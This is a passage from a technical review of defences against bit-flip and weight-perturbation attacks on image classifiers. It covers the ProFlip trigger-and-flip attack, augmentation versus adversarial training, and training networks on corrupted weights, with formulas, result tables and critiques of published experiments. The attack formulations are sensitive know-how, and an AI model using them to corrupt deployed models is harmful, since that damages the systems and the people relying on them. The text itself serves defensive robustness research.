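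The two networks trained on CIFAR-10 have a further problem. Their final layers had learned to recognise photographs and were then frozen, while the internal classifiers learned digits. Basic ProFlip looks for flips that push the final layer towards the target class. If the target was class 2, the attack pushed the final layer towards birds, which are class 2 in CIFAR-10. The test, however, counted how often the internal classifiers answered "2", and there is little reason for flips that favour birds to increase that count.

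If the attack worked this way, a low success rate on these networks provides almost no evidence about the defence. Saragih and colleagues noticed that the ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 resisted the attack better than the one trained on MNIST, and suggested that the CIFAR-10 network had learned more general features. They also noted that VGG16 did not show the same pattern and called for more testing. A mismatch between the attack and the classifiers would explain the low rates on both CIFAR-10 networks more simply. It would also mean that only the two MNIST networks tested the defence fairly, and on one of those augmentation did no better than no treatment.

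### The accuracy results

The clearest result in the table is that augmentation raises perturbed accuracy, which averages 87 percent with augmentation, 66 percent without treatment and 64 percent with ROB. But the test heavily favours augmentation. Saragih and colleagues perturbed the test images with the same five alterations used to train the augmented classifiers, and the only other perturbation was Gaussian noise. The improvement is real, because the classifiers had not seen the test images, but it shows that they had learned to handle five familiar kinds of change. It does not show how well they would handle a new kind, such as fog or a change in contrast.

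Saragih and colleagues expected ROB to lower perturbed accuracy. They reasoned that training on the outputs of a flipped network would dilute what the classifiers learn about normal images, as earlier researchers had found when they trained networks on adversarial inputs. Compared with no treatment, ROB lowered perturbed accuracy by 4.8, 6.2 and 9.7 points on three networks and raised it by 12.7 points on the fourth. The exception was again the ResNet-32 trained on MNIST, whose untreated classifiers were suspiciously weak. If those classifiers were just badly trained, the results on the other three networks give some support to the expectation that ROB lowers perturbed accuracy.

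FGSM is a fairer test in one respect, because none of the classifiers had trained on it. The benefit of augmentation is large at $\epsilon = 0.1$, where accuracy on the ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 is 82.0 percent with augmentation, 49.3 percent untreated and 24.6 percent with ROB. The advantage is less consistent for small perturbations. At $\epsilon = 0.05$, the augmented classifiers on the VGG16 trained on MNIST have the lowest accuracy of the three sets, at 88.5 percent, while the other two are close to 94 percent.

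On the MNIST networks, the internal classifiers can also be compared with the original network, since both had learned digits. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, the original ResNet-32 and VGG16 have 94.7 and 93.3 percent accuracy, slightly more than any of the classifiers attached to them. Classifiers trained with augmentation are more accurate than the original networks only at larger values of $\epsilon$. So part of augmentation's benefit at 0.1 is to restore robustness that the networks lost when early exits were added, which is also how Saragih and colleagues explain it.

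FGSM is a weak attack, however, because it takes only a single step. With random exits, the result also depends on which classifier's loss the attack uses. Saragih and colleagues give the formula with a single loss and do not say which exit it belongs to. If the gradient came from one classifier and another made the prediction, that mismatch may partly explain why some attacked images were still classified correctly. High accuracy against FGSM is therefore poor evidence of robustness to stronger attacks.

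A more basic problem is that the two accuracy tables disagree with each other. When $\epsilon$ is zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, so accuracy should match clean accuracy to within a few tenths of a point, the most that the random exits would normally change it. On several networks it does not:

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | FGSM accuracy at $\epsilon = 0$ |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16, MNIST, augmentation | 99.3 | 95.1 |
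| VGG16, CIFAR-10, ROB | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, untreated | 92.9 | 99.2 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, augmentation | 90.7 | 99.0 |
| ResNet-32, CIFAR-10, no internal classifiers | 84.6 | 73.8 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10, no internal classifiers | 89.4 | 81.6 |

The augmented classifiers on the VGG16 trained on MNIST have the best clean accuracy in their group in one test and the worst in the other. The differences in the last two rows are even more surprising, because a network without internal classifiers has no random exits and should give the same answers every time. The two tests may have used different saved versions of the networks or prepared the images differently.

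Another possible explanation for the three middle rows is that the final layer was among the exits in one test but not in the other. Where it was included, it would have assigned photograph classes to some of the digits and nearly always been wrong. This would not explain the other rows, and Saragih and colleagues do not comment on any of the differences.

This discrepancy is too small to overturn the large gaps against FGSM. But if measurements of what should be the same quantity can differ by 4 to 11 points, we can't use clean accuracy to decide which training is better, and it is hard to rely much on ASR differences of 1 to 4 points.

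### The trigger may explain the result

ProFlip changes the image as well as the weights, and this offers a way for augmentation to lower ASR without giving any protection against corrupted weights. The attack begins by finding neurons near the end of the network that strongly influence the target class. It then fills a small square of the image with pixels that drive those neurons to high values and push the network towards that class. Only after this does it look for bits to flip. The loss for designing the trigger is

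$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{trig}} = \lambda_1\,\mathrm{MSE}\big(a(x^*),\,c\big) + \lambda_2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(f(x^*;w),\,t^*\big),$$

where $x^*$ is the image with the square added, $a(x^*)$ is the activity of the selected neurons, $c$ is the high value that the attacker wants them to reach, and $t^*$ is the target class. MSE is the mean squared difference and CE is the usual classification loss. The attacker minimises this with the weights $w$ still intact, so the trigger is already an attack on the uncorrupted network.

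Chen and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) on undefended networks, first with the trigger alone and then again after flipping bits. SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers.

| Dataset and network | ASR, trigger only | ASR, trigger and flips | Bits flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 51.0 | 97.9 | 12 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG16 | 84.6 | 94.8 | 16 |
| SVHN, VGG16 | 83.5 | 94.5 | 20 |
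| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 44.2 | 94.3 | 15 |

On the two VGG16 networks, the flips add only 10 or 11 percentage points to the success rate of the trigger alone. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, enlarging the square trigger from 6.25 to 11.8 percent of the image raises its success rate without flips from 25.7 to 66.3 percent. A defence that makes a network less responsive to a strange patch could therefore lower ProFlip's ASR substantially while leaving the network just as vulnerable to flipped bits.

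Random erasing is much like training against a trigger patch, because it teaches a classifier to recognise a digit despite an irrelevant patch. Chen and colleagues put their trigger in the bottom right corner, where it covered just under a tenth of each CIFAR-10 image, and Wang and colleagues used a trigger of the same relative size. In MNIST, that corner is nearly always black, so a classifier trained on unaltered digits has almost never seen anything bright there and may respond unpredictably. One trained with random erasing and translation has seen patches all over the image and ink at its edges.

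This is an inference that Saragih and colleagues do not discuss, but some of their results fit it. On the ResNet-32 trained on MNIST, the network with the largest differences in ASR, the three kinds of training rank in the same order on perturbed images, against FGSM at 0.1 and against ProFlip, as one would expect if sensitivity to changes in the image drove all three results. Such sensitivity would also explain how ASR could reach 34.9 percent on a network where most images left through early exits, because the trigger acts from the first layer onwards, wherever the flips are.

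The other networks fit less well. On both networks trained on CIFAR-10, ROB does worse than no treatment on perturbed images but slightly better against ProFlip. The differences in ASR are only 1.5 and 0.8 points, so they may be noise. Random erasing may also not be enough, because its rectangles are arbitrary, whereas the attacker designs the trigger to affect the hidden layers as much as possible, and those layers are frozen. The internal classifiers can learn to discount an unusual hidden output but cannot stop the trigger from producing it. If they learn to discount unusual outputs in general, though, some of that tolerance might carry over to outputs distorted by flipped bits, and augmentation would then protect the network, though indirectly.

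### A test without a trigger

To separate these explanations, one would measure the effects of the trigger and the flips separately on the same three sets of classifiers:

| | Intact weights | Flipped weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under flips alone |
| Images with the trigger | ASR from the trigger alone | ASR from the full attack |

Saragih and colleagues report the top left and bottom right cells. Measuring the bottom left, the trigger without bit flips, would have taken little extra work. In paridhi26's instructions, the user generates the trigger with one script and runs the bit search with another, so the attack success rate (ASR) could be measured between the two. If augmentation reduced the success of the trigger alone as much as that of the full attack, the 2024 result would be evidence about patches in images rather than corrupted weights.

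The top right cell is the one that matters for corrupted weights. The code already outputs a version of it, accuracy after the attack, although the paper omits it. But ProFlip selects flips that preserve accuracy on ordinary images, so this accuracy would probably be high for every kind of training.

An untargeted attack such as *Bit-Flip Attack* would be a better choice, because it does as much damage as possible through the weights and never alters an image. Wang and colleagues ran one against the full Aegis defence on CIFAR-10 and found that the number of flips needed to reduce accuracy to chance rose from 20 to 96 for ResNet-32 and from 24 to 74 for VGG16. They did not repeat the test without ROB, so the result does not show how much of the improvement came from training the classifiers. TA-LBF also needs no trigger but would be a poor substitute, because neither its basic nor its adaptive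 form corrupts the hidden layers that feed the internal classifiers.

The flips would have to be in early layers to affect most of the classifiers. One could restrict the search to the first few layers, apply the same flips with each of the three sets of classifiers, and compare accuracy on unmodified digits at each exit. The attacker should then search again with the internal classifiers included, in case one set has only moved its weak points. Each kind of training would need several runs from different starting points and the same total number of passes. Testing augmentation without random erasing would show how much depends on it. None of this would take much compute with networks of this size.

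If the augmented classifiers stayed more accurate than the untreated ones under the same flips, augmentation would be protecting against corrupted weights after all. If they lost as much accuracy as the untreated ones while the ROB classifiers stayed accurate, the trigger would probably explain the 2024 result. No one appears to have published such a test or a replication of the original comparison.

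## What adversarial training does for inputs and for weights

In the Aegis experiment, augmentation helped a good deal against FGSM, a single-step attack, on pictures of digits. It helped very little against a stronger attack on photographs. Yoo and Yoon (2025), in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*, trained whole networks with five kinds of augmentation, and an attack of only seven steps fooled every one of them on more than 99 percent of images. Adversarial training does much better against such attacks, but the little evidence there is suggests that it may make a network's weights more fragile.

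### Augmentation under a multi-step attack

Yoo and Yoon trained WideResNet-40-2, an image classifier of moderate size, on CIFAR-10 and compared ordinary training with five published augmentation methods. AugMix applies chains of simple operations, such as rotation and translation, to copies of an image and blends the copies. RandAugment applies a few operations drawn from a fixed list. PixMix blends in fractals and other patterned pictures, DeepAugment distorts the image inside an image-to-image network, and StyleAug renders it in a different style. All five are more elaborate than the alterations in the Aegis experiment, but they also leave the label unchanged and require no assumptions about an attacker.

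The networks were then tested on CIFAR-10-C and against two PGD attacks. CIFAR-10-C is a standard set of damaged test images, with 15 kinds of damage such as noise, blur and fog, each at five severities. The $L_\infty$ attack takes seven steps and can change each pixel value (on a scale from 0 to 1) by at most 8/255. The $L_2$ attack takes twenty steps, and the Euclidean length of its whole change can be at most 0.5. The table gives error rates in percent, averaged over three networks for each method.

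| Training | Clean images | CIFAR-10-C | PGD, $L_2$ | PGD, $L_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8 | 30.5 | 77.7 | 98.5 |
| AugMix | 4.4 | 15.2 | 70.7 | 99.6 |
| RandAugment | 4.2 | 19.7 | 76.3 | 99.9 |
| PixMix | 4.3 | 10.6 | 65.2 | 99.5 |
| DeepAugment | 19.1 | 31.9 | 91.1 | 100.0 |
| StyleAug | 9.4 | 30.5 | 91.1 | 100.0 |

PixMix cuts the error on damaged images by 20 points, or almost two thirds. About 5.5 of those points come from better overall accuracy, since its error on clean images also falls, and the rest come from greater tolerance of damage. None of the augmentation methods help against the $L_\infty$ attack. The augmented networks do slightly worse than the ordinary one, although differences this close to 100 percent mean little. The pattern is the same on the other three image sets that Yoo and Yoon tried. On ImageNet they allowed the attack only two steps and a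 change of 2/255, and error still exceeded 99.6 percent with every method.

The attack in the $L_2$ column, where the results look more hopeful, is much milder. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, and changing each by 8/255 gives a change of $L_2$ length 1.74, more than three times this attack's limit of 0.5. The attack may not reach that limit. Its twenty steps, which Yoo and Yoon set at 0.0125 each, add up to 0.25, so it can reach 0.5 only if it starts from a random point some way from the original image. The 12 points that PixMix gains here are best read as protection against small perturbations.

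### Why random changes miss the worst direction

It may seem odd that a network can cope with fog, blur and heavy noise but fail on a change too small to see. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain this with a linear classifier, for which the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Suppose the boundary lies at distance $d$ from an image, and we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can cause an error. That part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels the image has. The error rate in noise, $\mu$, is the chance that this number exceeds $d$:

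$$\mu = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{\sigma}\right), \qquad\text{so}\qquad d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$.

With $\sigma = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1 percent, the distance $d$ to the nearest error is 0.23. The typical length of the noise is much greater. It is $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of pixel values, or 5.54 for a CIFAR-10 image. The classifier therefore gets 99 out of 100 noisy images right at a typical distance of 5.54, even though there is an error more than 20 times closer. Random noise almost never reaches that error because nearly all of the noise points in directions that don't affect the classification.

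The formula also shows why more augmentation of the same kind does not close the gap. If training cut the error rate in noise from 1 percent to 0.1 percent, the distance to the nearest error would grow only from 0.23 to 0.31, and at one error in a million it would be 0.48. Real networks do not get close to such rates. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise with $\sigma = 0.15$, it classified 99.9 percent of noisy training images correctly but only 77.5 percent of noisy test images.

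A similar calculation applies to the $L_\infty$ limit. Suppose a linear classifier gives every pixel value a weight of the same size, and every pixel value changes by $\epsilon$. An attacker can choose the signs of the changes so that all $n$ contributions to the score add up. With random signs, most contributions cancel and the typical total is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, which is about 55 for CIFAR-10. A random change would have to land about 55 standard deviations from the mean to match the attacker's. Nothing makes rotation or blur line up with the gradient either, although they are not random noise.

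Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers. For most test images, the nearest error they found with PGD was about as far away as the linear formula predicts from the network's error rate in noise. An adversarially trained network departed most from the formula, with errors further away than predicted. This is the desired result, since adversarial training targets the directions that random changes rarely hit.

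Random faults and chosen bit flips in the weights differ in much the same way.

### Training helps most against what it resembles

But adversarial training differs from augmentation in more than strength. Ford and colleagues also tested three CIFAR-10 networks on images with many kinds of damage. One was an ordinary network, one was trained on images with Gaussian noise of varying strength up to $\sigma = 0.1$, and one was a publicly released network trained against PGD. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over severities. The noise row is the mean of three kinds of noise, and the blur row is the mean of five kinds of blur.

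| Damage | Ordinary | Gaussian noise in training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 58.5 | 88.1 | 77.8 |
| Blur | 74.6 | 76.5 | 81.8 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 71.5 | 72.7 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 58.9 | 77.0 |
| All 15 kinds | 76.3 | 81.2 | 80.9 |

Training on noise and adversarial training tie on average accuracy, but training on noise is best against noise and adversarial training is better against blur. Both greatly reduce accuracy on fog and on changes of contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, the ordinary network is 85.7 percent accurate, the adversarially trained one 55.3 percent and the one trained on noise 19.4 percent. Training on stronger noise, with $\sigma$ up to 0.4, lowered average accuracy to 74.7 percent, below that of the ordinary network.

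Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, looked for a rule behind such results and found that an augmentation helps most when some of the images it produces resemble the damage in the test. To measure resemblance, they describe each transformation $t$ by the average shift it causes in the last hidden layer of an ordinary network. If $\hat f(x)$ is that layer's output for image $x$, the description is

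$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big].$$

The distance between an augmentation method and a kind of damage is then the distance from the average damage $c$ to the closest of many sampled augmentations $a$:

$$d = \min_{a}\, \big\| f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \big\|.$$

They take the closest sample rather than the average one, because networks learn a lot from rare examples. In one test, they trained on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it.

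Mintun and colleagues then trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine simple image operations. For 12 of the 15 kinds of damage in CIFAR-10-C, distance and error had a rank correlation above 0.6. Some operations help against damage they don't obviously resemble. Translation helps against motion blur, for example, because overlaying shifted copies of an image looks like blur.

If the gains come from training augmentations that resemble the test damage, they should shrink on unfamiliar damage. To test this, Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, CIFAR-10-$\overline{\text{C}}$, from ten kinds of damage that are unlike those in CIFAR-10-C but about as hard for an ordinary network. The ordinary network's error barely changed, from 27.0 to 27.1 percent. Error rose from 11.1 to 16.0 percent with AugMix, and from 17.0 to 23.8 percent with Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square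 patches. AugMix still beats ordinary training by 11 points on the new benchmark, so part of its benefit generalises, but Patch Gaussian keeps only about a third of its advantage.

Yoo and Yoon also report figures for CIFAR-10-$\overline{\text{C}}$, but they are hard to interpret. Their ordinary network has an error of 8.1 percent on the damaged images and 9.8 percent on clean ones, and all five augmented networks also do better on the damaged images. This could happen if the damaged images came from the training set. Whatever the cause, these figures should not count as evidence that augmentation helps with unfamiliar kinds of damage.

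The distance that Mintun and colleagues define could also help determine whether flipped bits shift an internal classifier's inputs in the same way as altered images do, which the Aegis experiment did not determine. Calculating it requires only the average shifts in a hidden layer and no new training. However, the distance predicted errors poorly for changes in brightness, and an average shift could fail to reveal flips that affect different images in different ways.

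### Augmentation inside adversarial training

Nothing forces a choice between the two methods. One can alter an image first and then search for the worst small perturbation of the altered image:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\, \mathbb{E}_{t} \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(f(t(x)+\delta;w),\,y\big).$$

*Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (2021) reports that adding data augmentation to adversarial training improves robustness if the final network uses a running average of the weights from the course of training instead of the last set of weights. An earlier study had found that adding augmentation did not improve robustness. Late in adversarial training, a network often overfits, continuing to improve on attacked training images while getting worse on attacked test images. Augmentation helps because it reduces this overfitting, and averaging the weights helps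 more when there is less of it.

The most effective augmentation was CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels to match. CutMix is not generic augmentation as defined here because it changes the label, although the pasted rectangle resembles random erasing. It raised robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) on CIFAR-10 from about 57.2 to 60.07 percent. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) combined CutMix with extra training images from a generative model and reached 64.20 percent with a very large network, a record at the time for training without additional real images.

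These figures can be roughly compared with those for augmentation alone, because both papers allow the same change of 8/255 per pixel as Yoo and Yoon do. The 60.07 percent is accuracy against AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks that is harder to withstand than seven steps of PGD. Adversarial training with CutMix therefore has an error of about 40 percent against the harder test, while augmentation alone has an error of 99 to 100 percent against the easier one. Adversarial training accounts for nearly all of that difference, and CutMix adds about three points.

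Combining adversarial training with data augmentation can also make a network less robust to attacks. Yoo and Yoon trained networks on FGSM perturbations of up to 8/255, with and without AugMix. Adding AugMix lowered the error on CIFAR-10-C from 24.1 to 15.4 percent, but raised the error under the $L_\infty$ attack from 94.6 to 98.4 percent, the level of an ordinary network. Even without AugMix, 94.6 percent is a poor result for adversarial training, so these networks are a weak example of the method. Networks trained only on single-step attacks sometimes learn to withstand little besides those attacks, which may have happened here.

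### Adversarially trained networks with damaged weights

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand the most harmful small change to an image, but it does not seem to protect the network when its weights change. Wang and colleagues cited findings that it does not stop bit-flip attacks. Dangarikar and Merkel (2026) later found, in *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models*, that it made a small network less tolerant of random faults.

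Dangarikar and Merkel trained a network with three convolutional layers and one dense layer on MNIST digits for ten ordinary passes. They then trained the adversarial version for five more passes on a mixture of normal digits and digits that PGD had altered by up to 0.3 per pixel. To simulate stuck-at-zero faults, which leave a weight permanently at zero, they set randomly chosen weights to zero in stages of 10 percent and measured accuracy on clean digits after each stage. They repeated the whole test five times. The adversarially trained network began to lose accuracy at lower fault rates than the ordinary one, and the gap between them was clear once more than 20 percent of the weights were faulty.

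They also tested adversarially trained networks that they had pruned by removing the smallest weights and then retraining. The table gives clean accuracy in percent for these networks, with the standard deviation over the five runs.

| Weights pruned | No faults | 40% of weights faulty | 80% of weights faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.4 ± 0.2 | 70.4 ± 31.1 | 11.8 ± 0.4 |
| 20% | 98.4 ± 0.1 | 80.9 ± 13.8 | 12.2 ± 1.6 |
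| 40% | 98.3 ± 0.2 | 93.6 ± 1.4 | 12.8 ± 2.0 |
| 60% | 98.4 ± 0.2 | 89.1 ± 7.0 | 11.4 ± 0.1 |
| 80% | 98.3 ± 0.2 | 72.4 ± 17.0 | 12.5 ± 2.1 |

The fall from 98.4 to 70.4 percent is an imprecise estimate, because 70.4 is the mean of five networks with a standard deviation of 31. Since no run can exceed 100 percent, at least one network must have dropped below 40 percent, while others probably stayed well above the mean. Dangarikar and Merkel say that the result depends heavily on which weights fail, and that five runs can show the direction of an effect but not its size. They plot a curve for the ordinary network without giving the figures, so the spread in the most important comparison is unknown.

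Another problem is that the adversarially trained network had fifteen passes of training, while the ordinary one had ten. Longer training could change how a network distributes computation across its weights, whatever images it trains on. Fault tolerance also varied among networks that all had adversarial training. At 40 percent faults, those with 40 percent of their weights pruned were 23 percentage points more accurate than the unpruned ones. A control with fifteen passes of ordinary training would have shown whether the extra passes matter.

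Dangarikar and Merkel hypothesize that adversarial training moves the decision boundary away from the training images and that faults push it back. This would explain why attacks on images succeed more often once weights have failed. It does not obviously explain the loss of accuracy on clean digits, because a boundary that starts further away should have more room to move before it reaches them.

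Stuck-at-zero faults also differ greatly from bit-flip attacks. A weight of 0.02 that sticks at zero changes by 0.02, whereas flipping its sign bit changes it by about 0.5 in the 8-bit example used earlier. The experiment makes small, untargeted changes to a huge number of weights, while an attacker makes large changes to a few chosen ones.

MNIST is an unusual dataset for adversarial training because nearly every pixel in it is close to black or white, so a network can remove a perturbation of 0.3 by treating every pixel as fully black or fully white. Ford and colleagues examined an adversarially trained MNIST network that seems to have learned this trick, and it did worse than an ordinary network on most other changes to the images. When they set a fifth of the pixels to black or white at random, its accuracy was 27.5 percent, compared with 81.4 percent for the ordinary network. If Dangarikar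 and Merkel's network relied on the same trick, a few weights in its first layer may have provided most of the protection, and losing them would do a lot of damage. Its fragility would then be peculiar to MNIST. Nobody has checked whether this happened.

Yoo and Yoon provide some evidence from photographs. They measured how the loss responds to small weight changes in networks with ordinary training and in the ones they trained on FGSM perturbations. The first row below gives the largest standard deviation of random weight noise that keeps the loss within 0.05 of its original value, so higher is better. In the other two rows, lower is better.

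| Measure | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, adversarial | CIFAR-100, ordinary | CIFAR-100, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tolerated noise in the weights | 0.0060 | 0.0063 | 0.0056 | 0.0048 |
| Average loss with noisy weights | 1.01 | 1.25 | 2.37 | 2.95 |
| Sensitivity to the most harmful small change | 10.3 | 16.4 | 9.0 | 20.8 |

The adversarially trained network does worse in five of the six comparisons. The exception is tolerance of random noise on CIFAR-10, where it is about 5 percent better. The second row may exaggerate the difference because it records the loss, not the increase in loss, so a network that starts with a higher loss will score worse even if noise does it no extra harm. The third row is the most relevant to an attacker who chooses the changes, and its gap is large. But these networks had learned little resistance to PGD, so it is unclear whether better adversarial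 training would give the same result.

The earliest of these experiments is also the only one that measured accuracy under weight changes chosen by an attack. Tsai, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Singular Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained networks of four dense layers on MNIST and attacked them with a version of PGD that alters the image and the weights together over 100 steps. Adversarial training on images made a network less robust to changes in its weights than ordinary training did, and training a network to withstand changes in its weights made it only slightly more robust to changes in the images.

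Tsai and colleagues' networks have no bias terms, so a first-layer neuron cannot respond to a pixel only above some fixed brightness. This rules out the simplest form of the black-and-white trick and makes it less likely that the trick alone explains the fragility. However, they used different training settings for the adversarial and ordinary networks, and they show the results as contour maps, which makes the size of the difference hard to judge. Unlike flipped bits, the attack also makes a small change to every weight.

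Their mathematics gives some idea of why protection need not carry over. Consider a network with $L$ layers, and let $\|W^m\|_\infty$ be the largest total of absolute weights going into any one neuron of layer $m$. Either every weight in a hidden layer $N$ changes by up to $\epsilon_N$, or every pixel changes by up to $\epsilon_x$. The difference between the scores of two classes $i$ and $j$ then shifts by at most

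$$\text{weights:}\quad A_N\,\epsilon_N\,\|z^{N-1}\|_1 \qquad\qquad \text{inputs:}\quad A_N\,\epsilon_x \prod_{m=1}^{N}\|W^m\|_\infty,$$

$$\text{where}\quad A_N = \|W^L_i - W^L_j\|_1 \prod_{m=N+1}^{L-1}\|W^m\|_\infty .$$

Here $z^{N-1}$ is the output of the layer before $N$, and $A_N$, which appears in both bounds, is the most that the later layers can amplify an error. If adversarial training made a network less sensitive to input perturbations by reducing this amplification, the network would also tolerate errors in the weights of layer $N$ better. But adversarial training can also change the layers up to $N$, or arrange the weights so that the effects of a perturbation cancel, and neither change necessarily lowers the first bound. The formulas are upper limits and may be far from what a real network does, so they show only that one kind of robustness can improve without the other.

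Training can also improve robustness to both input and weight changes if it targets both. Tsai and colleagues added a penalty to adversarial training, based on their bound for changes in the weights. The best version increased the area under the accuracy surface, which covers the whole range of combined image and weight attacks, by about 24 percent compared with adversarial training alone. They did not train directly on the worst-case weights, which they called "not meaningful" because the attacker and the training procedure would both be adjusting the same weights. But the attacker can move the weights only a limited distance, while training can move them anywhere, including to places where the attacker's changes do less harm. Stutz and colleagues train networks against this kind of attacker, with a limit on the number of bits it may flip.

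## Training whole networks on corrupted weights

ROB adjusts only the classifiers that Aegis adds to a network. Other researchers train the entire network on simulated corruption. At each step, they corrupt the weights, measure the loss, and adjust every weight to reduce the loss under corruption. A network trained this way can withstand far more damage than an ordinary one. Most of the ordinary networks in these comparisons were already trained with augmentation, so any accuracy those networks lost under corruption was lost despite it.

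### The most harmful small change to the weights

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Neural Networks*, measure how far a small change to the weights can raise the loss. Write $w$ for the trained weights and $a$ for the change. If the change must have size $\epsilon$ and may affect at most $n$ weights, the worst case is

$$\Delta_{\max} = \max_{a \in S}\,\big[\mathcal{L}(w+a) - \mathcal{L}(w)\big], \qquad S = \{a : \|a\|_p = \epsilon,\ \|a\|_0 \le n\}.$$

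With $p=2$, the size of the change is its Euclidean length across all weights, and with $p=\infty$, it is the largest change to any single weight.

Nobody can compute this maximum exactly for a large network, but a small change raises the loss by roughly $a^{\top}g$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights. The change that maximises this estimate is easy to write down. Let $h$ be the gradient with all but its $n$ largest entries set to zero. Then

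$$p=2:\quad \hat a = \epsilon\,\frac{h}{\|h\|_2}, \qquad\qquad p=\infty:\quad \hat a = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(h).$$

The second formula is FGSM applied to weights instead of pixels. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true maximum as $\epsilon$ shrinks, if the loss is smooth and convex near the trained weights.

Random changes almost never come near this maximum. When all $k$ weights can change and $p=2$, the worst change raises the loss by about $\epsilon\|g\|_2$. A random change of the same length achieves some fraction $\eta$ of that, with probability density

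$$p(\eta) \propto (1-\eta^2)^{\frac{k-3}{2}}.$$

The average of $\eta^2$ is $1/k$, so with a million weights a random change typically has about a thousandth of the effect of a gradient-based one. Random noise is a poor guide to adversarial images for the same reason, but the gap is wider for weights because networks usually have many more weights than images have pixels. In a test on a language model, 99.5 percent of 10,000 random changes moved the loss by less than 0.00007. The gradient-based change was estimated to move it by 0.044, more than 600 times as much.

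The table shows accuracy in percent for a ResNet-34 on each dataset when every weight moves up or down by the same amount.

| Change to each weight | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, gradient-based | ImageNet, random | ImageNet, gradient-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.3 | 94.3 | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| 0.0001 | unchanged | 93.3 | unchanged | 62.2 |
| 0.001 | unchanged | 36.1 | unchanged | 22.2 |
| 0.01 | 75.1 | 10.0 | 30.3 | 0.1 |

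At 0.001, random changes have no visible effect on either network, while the gradient-based change removes most of both networks' accuracy. A network's tolerance of random noise in its weights is therefore no evidence that it can withstand an attacker.

### Training against the most harmful change

Sun and colleagues use the same estimate in training. For each batch of images they compute the gradient, apply $\hat a$ temporarily, and then update the original weights to lower a mixture of two losses:

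$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(w) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}(w+\hat a) \;\approx\; \mathcal{L}(w) + \alpha\epsilon\,\|g\|_{p/(p-1)}.$$

The approximation on the right assumes that all weights may change. It shows that the method in effect penalises steep gradients, so training favours weights where no small change raises the loss much.

The CIFAR-10 experiment counted the two losses equally and used a weight change of length 0.5 in training. The ordinary ResNet-34 used for comparison was already trained on randomly cropped and mirrored images. Corruption-resistant training raised clean accuracy from 94.3 to 96.1 percent. Under a gradient-based weight change of length 0.2, it raised accuracy from 71.4 to 87.9 percent. At length 0.5, accuracy rose only from 13.8 to 21.4 percent, and at length 1 both networks were close to guessing. The training therefore helps the network withstand larger weight changes,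 but large enough changes still make it fail.

Training on changes of length 0.5 gives surprisingly little protection at length 0.5. One possible reason is that the training changes came from the gradient of a single batch of 128 images, while the test used the gradient over the training set. The worst change for one batch may not be close to the worst for the whole dataset.

The gains on text were larger. For a small language model, a weight change of length 18 raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next word, from 70.1 to 452.0. With corruption-resistant training, perplexity was 68.3 on intact weights and 70.6 after the same change. In German-English translation, a weight change reduced an ordinary model's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 35.3 to 11.2. A model trained to resist corruption scored 31.3 under the same change.

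Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Parameter Defense by Multi-Step Risk Minimization*, replace the single change with $K$ smaller steps. After each step they recompute the gradient and, if the total change $a_k$ has grown too large, bring it back within the limit, as PGD does for images. They then minimise the average loss along the way:

$$\min_w \; \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{K+1}\sum_{k=0}^{K}\mathcal{L}(w+a_k)\right], \qquad a_0 = 0.$$

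The average includes both weak and strong changes, which should make training more stable. It did so for BERT, a pretrained language model. The single-step method failed to converge, while the multi-step version raised accuracy with intact weights from 92.0 to 92.8 percent on a sentiment task.

Their image results are weaker evidence about the value of extra steps. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues set $K=1$, which turns their objective into the earlier one with $\alpha = 0.5$. Clean accuracy over three runs was 96.34 percent, compared with 96.23 for their version of the earlier method and 94.46 for ordinary training. Nearly all of the improvement over ordinary training comes from corrupting the weights at all.

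The protection also depends heavily on the attack. Training raised the accuracy of a ResNet-101 from 49.7 to 88.2 percent against a single-step change of length 0.2, but only from 55.1 to 55.3 percent against a multi-step change of half that length. This looks like the same weakness found in networks trained on single-step attacks against images, which can also fail against multi-step attacks.

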